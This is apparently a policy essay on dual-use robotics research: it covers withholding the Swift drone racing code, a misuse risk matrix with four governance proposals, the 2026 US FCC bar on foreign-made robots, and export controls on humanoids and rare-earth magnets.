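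Withholding the code therefore seems to have delayed individuals and small groups who wanted Swift's whole system, including its camera processing, but to have made little difference to funded laboratories. This roughly fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of moderately skilled attackers. It also moderately hindered other scientists, who had the reward, the network's dimensions and the race recordings but could not run the original program to check whether some unreported detail explained its success. Given how little the team knew in 2023 about who might want the code, publishing the ideas and keeping back the finished tool was a sensible compromise, though it would have been more useful still if the team had set a date to reconsider it.

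### What makes robot software ready for misuse

Swift's team had no rules to follow. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, who works on arms control at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, complain that robotics has almost no guidance on what to release, whereas nuclear and biological research have a good deal. They think the field should write its own guidance before governments do it badly.

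Besides Betaflight and the Islamic State's drones, their evidence that open robot software ends up in war includes ROS-M, a military branch of the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS is a free collection of software that laboratories everywhere use to connect a robot's sensors, motors and programs. American and Chinese military users have also reportedly adapted Meta's Llama language models. These examples show that soldiers use open software, but they are weaker evidence of how much openness helped, because a large army that could not have ROS would pay somebody to write a substitute. An insurgent group could not do that, so the Islamic State's drones are stronger evidence.

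Open code can also be attacked. In 2024 someone tried to put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program that comes with most versions of Linux. Most ROS users in one survey said they spend too little on security. Righetti and Boulanin treat this as a separate problem from dual use, since the harm comes from a flaw in the software. The remedy is also the opposite, to keep the code open, because closing it shuts out people who might find the flaw.

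They judge the likelihood of misuse by the work's subject, its maturity and how it is released. Research on robot swarms, for example, offers more to an attacker than research on surgery. A compiled program with few settings, or a paper behind a subscription, is harder to misuse than open code. They expect the problem to grow as general models that can run many kinds of robot appear, since an attacker would have less engineering to do. They judge severity by who or what would be harmed, whether the harm would happen once or spread and recur, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or through a longer chain of events.

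### Scoring a surgical robot and a flight controller

Righetti and Boulanin's three-by-three risk matrix multiplies likelihood by severity and is meant to turn such judgements into a decision. In a separate illustration, they rank an open-source surgical robot as less risky than drone flight software, which is easier to misuse directly and can do harm on a larger scale. They don't give either a number, so the scores below are one reasonable attempt to do so.

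| Work | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Label in the matrix | Band beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, if harm to one patient counts as moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low | Low |
| Surgical robot, if any death counts as severe | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |
| Flight controller, judged by one drone | 3 | 2 | 6 | High | Medium and high |
| Flight controller, judged by every drone that could run it | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | High |

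The last two columns differ because the labels in the matrix's grid don't match its score bands. A score of three is "medium" in the grid but falls in the low band (one to three), which may require no action. A score of six is "high" in the grid but falls in both the medium band (four to six) and the high band (six to nine). A developer with a flight controller at six could read the instructions as a call for some precautions or as a reason to avoid the risk altogether. Changing the bands to 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9 would match every label in the grid, because the product of two numbers from one to three can only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9.

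The score measures how dangerous the work is but not how much a restriction would change, and tidier bands wouldn't fix that larger weakness. Betaflight scores six or nine, but deleting it would do very little because every drone maker who wants a copy has one. Swift's code might have scored lower, but in 2023 nobody outside the team had it, so withholding it could at least delay someone.

### Four proposals

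Righetti and Boulanin first propose that teachers discuss misuse and security while students design an actual robot, not only in a separate ethics class that students may think is irrelevant to engineering. A university can start this on its own. This teaching will take years to reach the people who run laboratories, so the proposal also includes workshops for them.

The second is to reward researchers for assessing risk. Funders could require an assessment before they pay for a project, journals and conferences could count a serious assessment as a scientific contribution and require one for high-risk work, and professional societies could give prizes. Authors gave thin answers to the NeurIPS checklist, which suggests that another checklist would achieve little. A requirement from funders looks more promising, because it comes before the experiments and funders can refuse to pay for the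 project.

The third and most controversial proposal is moderation. Screeners would check robotics papers before they appeared on preprint servers, at conferences or in journals. Dangerous code would sit in a gated repository, whose users would face checks like those DNA suppliers often run on customers. A professional society would sort research into risk levels. Low-risk work would face no extra requirements, medium-risk work some, and high-risk work more. Work classed as unacceptable would lose access to mainstream venues. A committee would also keep a record of real cases of misused robotics research.

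Gating is more likely to work than screening. A screener would have to recognise danger from the description of a method, in a field with thousands of papers and no list like the biologists' seven classes. A gate could cover a handful of packages, and the people who built them could say which ones a stranger could run. But an American laboratory that gated its code might lose the export exemption for published software, and authors who disliked the gate could post their files elsewhere. The record of real cases should come first, because without it, setting a risk level mostly means guessing which open programs turn up in weapons and crimes.

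In the shorter version for engineers, published in IEEE Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin say that harm from open robotics is more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research. That is probably right, but their own matrix also includes severity. A home-made armed robot might kill several people, whereas an engineered virus could kill millions, so robotics doesn't need rules as strict as biology's.

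The last proposal is for roboticists to agree on red lines, or uses they will not support. The two researchers consider the robot makers' 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots too narrow and suggest that individual developers write forbidden uses into their licences. They concede that such rules may not stand up in court. Unlike national regulations, however, a licence travels with the code to every country.

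### The American bar on foreign-made robots

About six months after Righetti and Boulanin's paper, the US government restricted robots in a different way. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import or sell them. On 28 July 2026, on the instructions of security agencies, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list of equipment it may not authorise. A fact sheet, FCC (2026), lists humanoids and four-legged robots as examples.

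The legal definition is much wider. As Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains, it covers machines that move over the ground at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software that controls them. That takes in robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and delivery robots. It leaves out cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots bolted to a factory floor. (Foreign drones have been on the list since December 2025.)

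Whether a robot is "foreign-produced" depends on where it and its parts are made, not on who owns the company. The bar does not apply to a robot made in a US factory if American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The rule applies equally to humanoids from Germany, Japan and China. In practice it mainly affects China, which accounted for about 85% of the humanoids put to work in 2025, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

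The bar applies to new models. Owners can keep the robots they have, shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and federal agencies can buy any model. A manufacturer can ask the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) for a "conditional approval", but must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. By late October seven companies had received one, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) and an earlier notice. They were American, Swedish, Indian and South Korean, and most made lawn mowers, floor cleaners or warehouse vehicles.

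The government gave two reasons for adding foreign-made advanced robots to the FCC's Covered List. Foreign suppliers could cut off robots and parts that American industry had come to depend on, and foreign governments or criminals could spy through the robots or take them over. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the incidents behind the second reason. In April 2025 researchers reported an apparent back door in Chinese robot dogs. That September, other researchers showed that an attacker could take over a Unitree robot and have it search for others nearby to infect. A flaw found in early 2026 exposed the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots.

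These are the hijackings that Vermeer and colleagues worried about, so the concern is reasonable, but the ban addresses it only loosely. It would allow a robot with the same flaw if it were built in Ohio, but require an exemption for a well-secured one from Korea. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* cites The Verge's observation that the exemption process includes no questions about security. Sidley's account is slightly more favorable, since applicants must say where the onboard software comes from, but it also describes detailed questions about hiring, factory space and investment. The ban makes more sense as a policy for bringing factories back to the United States than as a security measure.

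Adding robots to the FCC's Covered List nearly made existing robots less safe, because under rules that took effect in December 2025, the maker of a listed device may not alter it, even to install a security patch. The FCC had to waive that rule for robots on the same day, and the waiver for protective software updates lasts until at least 2029. Hardware changes still need individual permission, which the agency first granted in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

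### What laboratories lose

According to ABC News, the Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer. The American chip company Nvidia built its reference design for humanoid developers on a Unitree body.

An American laboratory that already has such a robot can keep using it and buy more of the same model. Problems begin when the manufacturer releases a better model, or when a discontinued part forces a change to the old one. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), expects the bar to cut researchers off from future cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He made this forecast the day after the announcement, but the shipping figures make it plausible.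 A university that has to pay several times as much for a robot will buy fewer, and smaller universities may buy none.

FCC rules still let companies import unauthorised devices in limited numbers for research and development. K&L Gates reports a proposal to cut this allowance for foreign robots from 4,000 units to 40, which would be enough for almost any laboratory. But permission to import a robot for testing does not let a dealer sell it, so a university might have to arrange the shipment itself or find a company willing to lend one. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports that on 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over robots and their parts and kept open the possibility of tariffs, which could add a further obstacle.

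None of this restricts what anyone may know. The definition of a barred robot mentions AI model weights only as something the machine contains. A student in Boston may still download a simulated Unitree robot, train it to walk, publish the controller and send it to a friend who owns the physical robot. The bar does not cover parts either, so the student could buy Chinese motors and build a humanoid from an open design. The student could also work with a Chinese laboratory, although a funder that copied the 2026 biology rules might refuse to pay for the collaboration.

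For the same reason, the ban does almost nothing to prevent others from using dual-use research to cause harm. An American company may still arm an American humanoid that runs a controller from a Chinese university. To limit misuse by restricting hardware, the government would have to consider what a robot can do and who is buying it, whereas this rule is based on where the robot comes from.

### Export controls

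A country could also block exports of humanoids and the software behind them. No export control anywhere seems to be aimed specifically at humanoids or at ordinary robot simulators.

The export control lists that the United States and the European Union share with their allies cover robots built to handle explosives, withstand intense radiation or work at altitudes above 30,000 metres. Officials wrote this entry with nuclear plants and munitions factories in mind, and a robot that can climb stairs and open doors doesn't meet any of its conditions. The military lists cover simulators specially designed for modelling weapons or for military training. A general physics simulator does not qualify, but one to which a laboratory has added rifles, targets and a reward for hitting them might.

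A humanoid designed to carry and fire a gun would generally need a licence as a military item, and embargoes and lists of banned customers cover even an unarmed warehouse robot. The remaining gap is the sale of a strong general-purpose humanoid to a permitted buyer who intends to arm it but has not said so.

China is best placed to close that gap, because it makes most of the robots and has imposed similar controls before. It has required export licences for certain drones and drone parts since 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring them for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which are used in the motors of a humanoid's joints. Elon Musk said that month that the magnet rules were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be put to military use. According to Stieler, China makes more than 90% of the world's supply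 of such magnets, so a company refused a licence would find it hard to buy them elsewhere.

Licensing works far better for magnets or 35-kilogram robots than for software controllers. Customs officers can open a crate, and a factory that makes thousands of motors is easy to find. A file the size of Swift's controller can cross a border in a second, and in most countries its author could avoid needing a licence by publishing it. Hardware controls restrict the part that a stranger can't copy, but they also affect nursing homes that want robots to help lift patients. They become less effective as more countries learn to make the parts.
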